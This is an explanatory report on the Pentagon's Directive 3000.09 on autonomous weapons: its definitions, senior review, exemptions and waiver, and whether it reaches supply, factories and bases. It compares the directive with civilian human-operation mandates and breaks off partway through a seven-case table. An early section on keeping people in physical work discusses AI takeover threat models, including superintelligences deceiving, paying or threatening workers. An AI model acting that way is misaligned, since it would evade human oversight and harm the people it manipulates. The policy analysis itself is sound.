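# Military rules on human judgment over autonomous systems, and whether they reach beyond weapons

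## What are these military rules, and what are they asked to replace?

Armed forces use AI and autonomous machines largely under rules they write themselves. Legislators who regulate civilian AI usually exempt the military, and defence ministries point to their own policies. The best known is Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The directive dates from 2012, and its current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, and several allied governments have similar policies.

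These rules grew out of a worry about machines that choose whom to kill. But most military work is of other kinds, such as driving supplies, repairing aircraft, making shells, and keeping a base's power and water running. Some people concerned with AI safety would like the law to keep humans in such work, both civilian and military. If armed forces stay exempt from that law, their own rules would have to keep humans in these jobs, and it is far from clear that rules about weapons can do that.

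### Statutes, directives and principles

A legislature passes a statute, which binds whomever it names. Courts apply the statute, and only the legislature can repeal it. In the United States, agencies write much of the detail in regulations, using powers that statutes give them. The ruling in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes an example. The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Transportation to make rules "for every area of railroad safety", the Secretary delegates that power to the Federal Railroad Administration, and the agency's rules bind private railroads. A railroad can challenge a rule in court, and the court must strike it down if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or beyond the agency's powers.

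A directive is a standing policy order that the Pentagon's leadership issues to its own organisation. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the current Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. It applies to the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other body inside the department. It does not apply to private companies, though manufacturers that hope to sell weapons to the Pentagon have good reason to read it. A directive can specify who must make a decision and when. Under this one, certain weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

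Principles are looser than rules like those in Directive 3000.09, which reprints the five AI ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under the principle headed "Responsible", personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they develop and use AI. The principle requires no one's signature and includes no test for how much care is enough. The principle headed "Governable" is closer to an engineering requirement because it calls for the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but it doesn't specify who should be there to do so. A principle can become stricter when a firmer rule incorporates it, as the directive does by requiring AI in weapons to be consistent with all five.

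### In the loop, on the loop

Asking which functions a machine performs without a person is more useful than calling the whole machine autonomous or not, as people often do. One truck may steer itself while a dispatcher picks the route, a soldier loads the cargo and a mechanic decides when to change the brakes. Directive 3000.09 takes this approach to weapons. Its stated purpose is to govern autonomous and semi-autonomous "functions", including those on armed platforms with a crew aboard.

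The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that the directive's categories depend on what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. Three common phrases match those categories:

- A person is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile belongs here. Nobody steers it after launch, but somebody picked what it would hit.
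- A person is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
- A person is "out of the loop" when the weapon, once activated, needs no further intervention.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" also apply to other work. An engineer driving a train is in the loop, while a controller who watches driverless trains and can stop them is on the loop. But the phrases mean little unless one specifies the function they describe. The same drone may have a person in the loop for firing and nobody in the loop for refuelling, so a rule about "human judgment over the use of force" covers only one of an army's many functions.

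### The case for keeping people in physical work

The argument for a law that keeps people in power plants, even if machines could run them, starts from a limit on what a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could do today. AI Impacts, a research group, considers a scenario in which a powerful AI kills everyone at once, without warning. It points out that winning a conflict takes more than making the other side lose. AI systems need electricity from a grid, and people run the power plants. The group concludes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for such a system, at least in a society like the present one.

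That claim is about the present, and the condition it describes may not last. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, has proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for when it ends. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra defines this as AI joined to enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing without human physical or mental labour. Such AI would keep operating even if a plague killed everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, judged this plausible within five to ten years.

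The proposal is to deliberately delay that milestone. A human-operation mandate is a law that requires a person to carry out a task, or to be present and able to stop it. If such mandates covered power, transport, mining and manufacturing, an AI that turned against people would still depend on human workers. There is also a political argument for the mandates. Governments have always needed soldiers, drivers and mechanics, who can refuse to cooperate, but a ruler with a fully automated economy and army would no longer need to care whether they refused.

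AI Impacts gives a reason why killing everyone would be self-defeating, but this does not show that a law requiring a person at the controls would prevent a takeover, because an AI that needs workers might deceive, pay or threaten them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, describes how this could happen almost by default. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarises, he suggests that superintelligences, systems far more capable than any human, could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. The workers would understand very little of what they were building. So a mandate helps only if the person in the job knows enough to notice that something is wrong and has the authority to stop it.

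Kokotajlo also argues that whoever builds a robot economy first stands to gain enormous economic and military advantages, which puts every rival under pressure to automate. That pressure would be strongest on armed forces, which civilian law tends to exempt. The exemption leaves a sizeable gap, because a large military has its own vehicles, depots, workshops, fuel and generators, which are a fair part of what Cotra's definition requires.

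### What a human-operation mandate looks like

Some civilian rules already require a person to be involved, though safety regulators wrote them to prevent accidents. The clearest example applies to the control rooms of American nuclear plants. In 10 CFR 50.54, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, requires a licensed operator to be "present at the controls at all times" while a reactor operates. Paragraph (m) also requires a senior operator in the control room unless the unit is in cold shutdown or refuelling. Only licensed people may handle the controls, and other equipment that could change the reactor's power may be used only with the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls.

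The fuller staffing numbers came in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Before that, a senior operator could be on call. The rule has always allowed exemptions for plants that can justify them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) describes a looser approach for plants seeking a licence under a new set of rules, Part 53. The applicant proposes its own minimum crew, and the commission's staff judge whether it is enough to keep the plant safe. The guidance anticipates plans in which one control room runs several sites, or in which staff follow the plant off site on portable devices. Part 53 still requires an operator to monitor the plant while anyone adjusts equipment that affects the reactor's power, but the number of staff and their location now depend on engineering analysis.

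Trains are a more contested case. Since June 2024 a federal rule has required at least two crew members aboard most trains, with several exceptions. Smaller railroads may run some trains with one person if they first notify the Federal Railroad Administration, adopt safety rules and fit an "alerter", a device that sounds alarms and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. The largest railroads need the agency's approval, which requires a risk assessment and 60 days for public comment. The agency approves only if one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The rule does not cover trains run by a remote control operator.

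The train crew rule took more than a decade to establish. In 2013, a train with a one-person crew carrying crude oil derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The agency proposed a crew rule in 2016 but dropped it in 2019, saying its data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A federal appeals court threw out that withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not answered the safety concerns most commenters had raised. The next proposal drew about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour. Six railroads and two trade groups then sued, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their arguments on 11 August 2026. The vote was 2–1, according to the union BLET, which credited the Trump administration with defending a rule it had inherited.

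Both American rules require people because they make the operation safer, and only as long as they do. A railroad may run with one person if it can show that one is as safe as two, and a reactor designer may propose fewer operators if it can show that fewer suffice. Such mandates will probably shrink as automation improves. The AI safety proposal needs a person to stay even after the machine has become the better operator, which neither rule was designed to ensure.

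The European Union's AI Act requires less of the person but applies much more widely. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the supply of electricity, water and gas. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. This puts a person on the loop, but the article sets no crew size and does not require anyone to do the work by hand.

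Article 14 also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly, so a separate machinery regulation mostly governs AI in factory machines.

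### The gap in the civilian law

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the Union market or puts one into service there, even from a third country. Its third paragraph exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation uses them. A private company that ran a shell factory with AI built and used only for defence would therefore have no obligations under Article 14. The exemption does not cover systems that also have civilian uses. If a supplier sells the same power-management system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still applies to it as a product, and the army gets a system with the oversight features built in.

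According to the Act's preamble, the exclusion is justified because national security belongs to the member states and public international law is the better framework for military AI. That is a serious argument where lethal force is concerned, because the law of war regulates attacks extensively. But it contains almost nothing about whether a person should run the pumps at a naval base. For such support functions, the exclusion removes the civilian rule and leaves whatever the armed forces have decided for themselves.

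Five tests determine whether those internal rules could fill the gap, and the train-crew rule gives a sense of what doing fairly well on each looks like.

- Scope: which activities does the rule cover? The crew rule covers most trains and lists its exceptions.
- Content: what must the person actually do? Two people must be aboard, a requirement that an inspector can check by counting.
- Force: who can enforce it? The agency can act against a railroad, and a court can overrule the agency.
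- Durability: who can change it, and how hard is that? The agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that survive a lawsuit, as it learned in 2021.
- Visibility: who can see whether anyone is keeping it? The agency publishes each petition for special approval, and a railroad that wins one must report its safety data every year.

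## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can choose their own targets and weapons that attack only what a person has chosen. It bans neither kind, but it requires designers of both to allow human judgment. Only weapons that choose their own targets need two rounds of senior approval, and some of those are exempt or can get a waiver.

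The January 2023 version of the directive appears to still be in force. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was due by 3 September, but searches up to early December 2026 found no new version. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the existing text as current on 23 September.

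### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack. In a semi-autonomous weapon system, an operator selects the individual targets or "specific target groups".

A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and steer itself through the final approach, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Fire-and-forget missiles are a borderline case, because the missile's sensor will home in on whatever is in its field of view. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if operators follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view. The category therefore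 depends on how people use a weapon as well as on what it can do.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how large a "specific target group" can be. If "enemy tanks" counted as one, a drone that hunted tanks across a whole province would be semi-autonomous, since an operator had selected tanks. The 2012 directive didn't define the phrase. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, which excludes general classes of targets and even a type as narrow as one model of tank. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text because it determines how much a weapon can do before it counts as autonomous (Scharre, 2023, *Noteworthy*).

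Operator-supervised weapons, which have a person on the loop, still count as autonomous because they need no further input to attack. The operator must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as "a person", so a second AI watching the first would not count as supervision.

None of these definitions mentions AI, yet some of the most consequential AI is in software that is separate from any missile or drone. CSIS argues for updating the definition so that software which merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also calls for an update but would keep the basic structure.

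### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The human judgment standard applies to every weapon the directive covers, including those that need no senior approval. Under the standard, weapons "will be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. This requirement applies to the people who design and buy weapons, and does not oblige anyone to be watching when the weapon fires.

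The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. But no provision sets a minimum crew or requires anyone to be in a particular place, so an inspector has nothing to check that is as simple as whether an operator is at a reactor's controls.

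According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires broader human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of front, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there, sets a boundary and a time limit, and launches. That commander has exercised judgment, even though the weapon will choose which vehicles to attack. The U.S. government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), written for international talks on autonomous weapons, described such a use in its list of ways to use autonomy, which included attacking specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

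The directive does not define "appropriate". The U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) called it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level could differ by weapon, by type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

This flexibility has a good practical justification. When dozens of missiles approach a ship, its crew may not have time to approve each interception. A rule that always required human approval would forbid the automatic modes of the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which exist for such attacks. But a rule loose enough to allow those modes would probably be too loose for a drone searching for vehicles near a town.

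Officials have also explained why they prefer "judgment" to "control". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reported on a Pentagon briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023. An unnamed official there said that "control" had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment. The 2023 text therefore dropped a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official also described this deletion as a matter of technical accuracy.

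CNAS (2016), the think tank where Scharre works, made a fuller case for human involvement without constant supervision. It argued that people need enough time, and enough information about the weapon, the targets and the situation, to decide that an attack is lawful, and that they also need to be able to decide when attacks should stop. It did not think people had to watch a weapon in real time, which they already cannot do with many cruise missiles. It also wanted limits on autonomy so that a failure could not become a catastrophe.

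Human Rights Watch replies that "control" is the better word because it includes both the mental judgment and the physical act of preventing harm. A commander who judges well at launch may learn ten minutes later that a family has moved into the area. If the commander has no way to call the weapon back, judgment at launch would not be enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise held in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that people must keep control over weapon systems and the use of force.

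Human Rights Watch prefers the phrase "meaningful human control", which is more common in international debate. "Meaningful" is not obviously more precise than the Pentagon's "appropriate". The larger difference is that Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that select and engage targets without such control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon's standard includes no ban, so in principle a designer can satisfy it for any kind of weapon.

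Human Rights Watch also objects that the directive leaves unclear who determines what is appropriate. The review procedure partly answers this, since three senior officials decide for the weapons that reach them and decisions on the rest stay within the ordinary chain of design and purchase. In both cases the Pentagon judges its own weapons. Article 36 (2013), a British campaign group, argued that national weapon reviews would not be enough unless a specific legal obligation required reviewers to check for human control. The directive lists things for its reviewers to verify, but the entry on human judgment only repeats the word "appropriate".

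### The senior review

The first approval comes before "formal development" and the second before fielding. In a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product it means to buy. In smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, which comes once engineers have dealt with the main technical risks. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon acquired it. A prototype counts as fielded if a unit uses it in operations, but not if the unit is only testing it.

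Earlier research needs no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive did not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. The news site Breaking Defense pointed out that the most advanced autonomous projects, including the Navy's experimental Sea Hunter ship, were still in that phase.

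The part of the Pentagon that wants the weapon sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group then supports the review. Its members come from the offices for policy, research, acquisition, testing, AI and law, and from the Joint Staff. The group makes no decisions. As Breaking Defense reported, Horowitz described its job as gathering the information that senior leaders need, or putting "the paper package together". Three officials then decide, and without their approval nobody may develop or field the weapon. The Department of Defense requires them to verify different things at each stage:

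| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Policy, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned use | Demonstrations show that the equipment, procedures and training allow it |
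| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions | No separate entry |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of the risk to them | No separate entry |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
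| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct its behaviour |
| Operators | No separate entry | They have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI principles | Its use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

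A weapon that cannot finish an attack within its time and area limits must break it off or get more input from an operator. Scharre rightly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography", but the directive sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The limits must match what the commander and operator intend, so a commander may be able to order a long search over a wide area. The fielding checklist has no separate entry on these limits, but they still apply at that stage because every weapon under the directive must go through tests that give "sufficient confidence" that it will respect them.

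Those tests must include opponents who try to defeat the system and a search for unanticipated behaviour. If the software changes after the initial operational tests, the weapon needs more testing to show that its critical safety features still work. The directive defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still carries out its mission, and it specifically rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never attacks.

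The legal review is a separate, older process. Wood and Hamilton explain that the Pentagon has had a policy since 1974 of reviewing whether a weapon could be used lawfully. The senior review deals with whether an autonomous weapon meets the Pentagon's own policy, and testing establishes what the weapon can do. A weapon could therefore be lawful and still fail the senior review, though all three processes draw on much of the same evidence.

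### Four exemptions and a waiver

The directive exempts four categories from the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
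3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by selecting only materiel targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

Weapons exempt from senior approval still have to meet the human judgment standard and go through testing and legal review. The Pentagon's purchasing guidance must also require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. Commanders must get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

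The directive comes closest to requiring human operation in its two exemptions for defensive weapons. A military service can skip two rounds of senior approval for such a weapon if it keeps an operator who can stop it. This gives the services a reason to keep an operator, but they can still remove the operator if they obtain both approvals.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be very wide. Unlike the one for crewed vehicles, it is not limited to fast or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog carrying supplies. An enemy might attack the robot, so the Army could, without senior approval, give it an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If the robot then wandered near some enemy tanks, it could fight them because tanks count as equipment, even though they usually have people inside.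 Kallenborn thought much depended on the word "defending", since in enemy territory almost any weapon on a drone might count as defending it.

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the senior review for weapons that are not exempt. The directive does not define such a need or put a time limit on the waiver. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process, and Human Rights Watch counts it among the directive's significant loopholes. The 2012 version listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and". The 2023 version lists four, joined by "or", so apparently any one of them can request a waiver alone.

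The waiver removes the two rounds of approval and their checklists, but not the human judgment standard, the testing rules or the duty to conduct a legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. The military department that wants the weapon must still meet those requirements, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it has.

### A loitering munition gets a software update

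A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. Suppose the Army wants to buy one whose operator marks a particular truck on a video feed. The munition then follows the truck and dives into it.

At the first step of the directive's flow chart, a weapon can skip the senior review if an earlier senior review already covers it or if it is meant only for semi-autonomous use. This munition is semi-autonomous because the operator chooses the truck, so the Army can go ahead under ordinary purchasing rules after recording why no senior review is necessary. The same would be true if the operator marked a particular convoy and let several munitions divide the trucks among themselves, since such a convoy is a specific target group.

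Then the manufacturer offers a software update that recognises one model of rocket launcher, so the operator can draw a box on a map and the munition will attack any launcher of that model it finds inside. A vehicle model is a type of target, which the 2023 definition does not count as a specific target group. The operator chooses the type, but the munition now selects the individual targets, which makes it autonomous. Even if it keeps the old mode as an option, it needs the senior review unless its autonomous mode is exempt.

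The munition now fails the chart's first test because it is no longer purely semi-autonomous and no earlier senior review covers it. It doesn't qualify for the other exemptions either. It is used to hunt launchers, not to defend a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden attack or to protect an uncrewed one, and its warhead makes its force lethal. The Army therefore has to send it for senior review. Giving the operator an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need the review because supervised weapons are exempt only when they are used for defence.

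Before development, the three officials would have to be satisfied that the munition stays inside its assigned area and that it stops or contacts the operator when its time runs out. They would also consider the risk to anything that isn't a target, such as a civilian truck with a similar outline. Before fielding, they would want results from tests in which an opponent used decoys, and evidence that operators understood when the software was likely to be wrong. The legal review would also have to be complete.

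The directive's timing for approvals is designed for a development programme with a recognisable beginning. An update to a drone already in service might never have its own preliminary design review, so the Army could have trouble saying when the first approval was due. The approval before fielding is harder to avoid, because the definition of fielding covers any route into operational use.

Suppose engineers retrain the munition on new images from the front six months after the officials approve it, so that it recognises a second launcher. The munition needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". The Army can ask the working group whether a new review is necessary, but does not have to.

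Wood and Hamilton explain that this is hard for systems that learn from data, because even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. An armed force may always be using an old version if it reviews each one thoroughly, but treating each retraining as minor may leave it with a weapon quite unlike the one officials approved. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms that want them, so that review can run alongside development. That should make the evidence available sooner, though someone would still have to decide how much change requires a new review.

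### What changed in 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in 2023, but Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years, and Horowitz said that deadline prompted the revision.

Much of the revision's added length explains how to get a weapon reviewed. Scharre recalls that under the 2012 text, an official with a new weapon could not easily find out whether it needed approval or where to apply, and nothing in the purchasing process required anyone to ask. The revision added an address for requests, the working group, the flow chart and the written record for exempt weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking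 Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Both have a point, but a clearer procedure is also harder for officials to overlook.

Some of the additions made the rules stricter. The old text required attacks to stay within a timeframe that matched the commander's intentions, and the revision added limits on area and other conditions. It also specified when a modified weapon needs new approval, required reviewers to consider risks to things that are not targets, and added the Pentagon's AI principles.

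Other changes loosened the rules, especially on where the supervisor has to be. In 2012, the exemption for defensive weapons applied to those located at the crewed base, vehicle or ship they protected. According to Scharre, this put people close enough to shut a malfunctioning weapon down by hand. The 2023 text allows "networked defense", in which the weapon can be far from the base it protects and from the person supervising it. It also adds an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

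According to Breaking Defense, this could mean that the weapon still fires if the network fails, even with nobody on site and the remote operator cut off. That might save lives if an enemy jammed the network just before a missile attack, but it might also kill people if the system fired in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

It is not clear that the directive permits this. An operator-supervised weapon must by definition let its operator stop an attack, even when something has failed, and the directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. But it contains no specific instruction for a broken link. The Department of Defense's 2012 version did have one for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If such a weapon lost contact, it was not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. A weapon designed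 to select and attack such targets would now count as autonomous and would usually need senior review, which partly makes up for the omission.

Human Rights Watch considered several changes of wording harmful, though some of its objections are stronger than others. The old text called for measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that the new wording is softer. Human Rights Watch also noticed that "shall" had become "will". The official at the January briefing attributed this change to the Pentagon's style guide, which does tell drafters not to use "shall".

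The directive is meant to prevent a kind of accident it calls an "unintended engagement". The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, defined this as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 version replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against". Human Rights Watch feared that this left out harm to bystanders and civilian buildings near a legitimate target. But both definitions also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so the change is probably smaller than it looks.

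The central parts of the directive stayed as they were. The senior review kept its two stages, and the Deputy Secretary could still waive it. The core definition of an autonomous weapon system lost only the word "human". The drafters also kept "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase at the centre of the American position in United Nations talks. Scharre thought changing it would have been very significant.

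## Does the directive cover supply vehicles, factories or bases?

Directive 3000.09 does not cover supply vehicles, factories or the running of bases. It applies to weapon systems with some autonomy, and it expressly excludes unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. A base may have weapons that the directive covers, such as a gun that shoots down drones, but the human judgment standard concerns only the use of force. The Pentagon could automate the base's power plant, warehouses and repair shops without breaking the directive.

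The directive's scope is partly open to argument because the Pentagon's dictionary defines "weapon system" broadly enough to include equipment and services that support a weapon. It is also unclear how the directive treats software that picks targets for other weapons.

### What the directive excludes

Paragraph 1.1.a of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design and purchase through testing and use. It also covers the force they apply, whether lethal or non-lethal, kinetic (physical impact, such as a bullet or a blast) or non-kinetic (such as jamming a drone's radio). The directive therefore covers an autonomous robot that patrols a base's fence if it can stun an intruder, but not if it only carries a camera.

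Paragraph 1.1.b lists what the directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms (vehicles, ships and aircraft without weapons), with or without a crew and however autonomous
- unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided missiles
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

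The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms" but had no separate clause for systems that are not weapons. The 2023 version also excluded unarmed platforms with people aboard and added the general clause at the end. This probably changed little in practice, since the 2012 directive also applied only to weapon systems, but it left less room for argument. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, noted a similar change in the statement of purpose, from "manned and unmanned platforms" to "armed platforms". He took this to clarify that the directive does not apply to, for example, an unarmed surveillance drone.

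No later version appears to have changed the list of exclusions. But according to CSIS, NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, so the list could change.

The exclusions fit the directive's purpose, which is to prevent weapons from attacking the wrong people or things. An unarmed truck cannot attack a target, although it can run somebody over. Other rules may apply to the truck, and any requirement for a driver would have to come from them.

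### Where supply and production appear

The 2023 directive mentions "logistics support" twice. The heads of the military departments must design weapons that allow human judgment over the use of force, including by developing tactics, training and logistics support for those weapons. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must do similar work for operations that involve several services. The 2012 version assigned this work only to the services and some other Pentagon bodies.

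The directive now lists logistics support under the duty to allow human judgment, but its wording doesn't require human judgment over logistics itself. The judgment in question is "over the use of force", and logistics helps make it possible. If a drone's control station breaks and the unit has no spare parts, the operator can no longer supervise the drone. The services therefore have to plan for spare parts, but a driverless truck could deliver them.

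The directive mentions production in its definition of "failure", which lists enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" as a possible cause of a weapon's failure, along with jamming, decoys and coding errors. An enemy might, for instance, get a subcontractor to install altered chips that make a missile misidentify its target. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of such failures through measures such as tamper protection, cybersecurity and testing.

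The risk of infiltration gives the Pentagon a reason to check its suppliers, but not to keep people on the production line. A designer worried about infiltration might even prefer fewer workers, since any of them could be an infiltrator. The directive's list of causes is open-ended, so it could include sabotage by an AI system running the factory. But the directive deals with such problems by requiring that the finished weapon be protected and tested, and does not require anyone to supervise the AI in the factory.

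Bases appear only as places for weapons to defend. Nothing in the directive concerns their power, water or buildings.

### How much does "weapon system" include?

The directive's glossary does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary. *Weapons System*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, quotes that dictionary's definition. It covers one or more weapons together with what they need for self-sufficiency, namely "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel" and the means of delivering and deploying them.

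This is much broader than the everyday meaning. A Patriot battery, for example, would include its radar, control station, generators and crew as well as its launchers and missiles. Because the battery also needs fuel and fresh missiles, one could argue that the trucks bringing them are "related equipment" and that the directive therefore applies to the trucks. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) has some authority here because it is the primary source of terms for the Pentagon's policy documents.

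The argument that supply vehicles are part of a weapon system conflicts with the directive's express exclusion of unarmed platforms. Lawyers usually give a specific provision priority over a general definition. Most army trucks serve some weapon, so if that made them part of a weapon system, the exclusion would cover very little. The clause on "systems that are not weapon systems" is less helpful, because its meaning depends on the same dictionary definition.

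Whether the directive covers buildings and fixed equipment depends more on what a weapon requires for "self-sufficiency". A generator attached to a launcher seems to qualify, but a distant shell factory doesn't, because a gun with a full stock of ammunition can fire without it. A base's power grid is a less clear case, since a radar may use the grid every day and still have its own generator for emergencies. Repair work may be the support function that fits the definition best, because the definition includes services and weapons need repairs to keep working.

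Another reason for caution is that, according to the dictionary's notes, terms written for military doctrine, which guides how forces operate, may not suit the people who write policy. A definition that helps a planner list everything a missile battery needs to bring may not have been meant to determine which machines three senior officials must review.

Even if the broad reading were right, it would achieve little. If the directive applied to the generator of an autonomous missile launcher, the generator's software might need more rigorous testing and better protection against hackers, and any AI in it might have to follow the Pentagon's AI principles. But the human judgment standard would still concern the use of force, and the rules on controls would still be meant to help operators make decisions about targets, so neither would require anyone to stand next to the generator. The definition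 does include "personnel", but only those the weapon requires, so a crew that automation had made unnecessary would no longer be part of the system.

The directive also doesn't specify an edition of the dictionary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* lists one from December 2025, and NIST's entry quotes the definition without a date, so the current wording may differ. According to the Department of Defense's notes to the 2021 edition, the dictionary can change through new joint doctrine, a memorandum by the Secretary of Defense, or other routes. The Pentagon could therefore change the scope of Directive 3000.09 without amending it.

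### Seven cases

The table applies the Department of Defense's 2023 text to seven systems. Its last column shows where the directive requires weapon designers to allow human judgment.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Deciding clause | Human judgment over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncrewed supply truck | No | 1.1.b(2): unarmed platforms | Nothing |
| The same truck with a remotely fired gun | Yes, if the gun has some autonomy | 1.1.a(2): autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Firing, but not driving |
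| Automated shell factory | No | 1.1.b(7): not a weapon system | Nothing |
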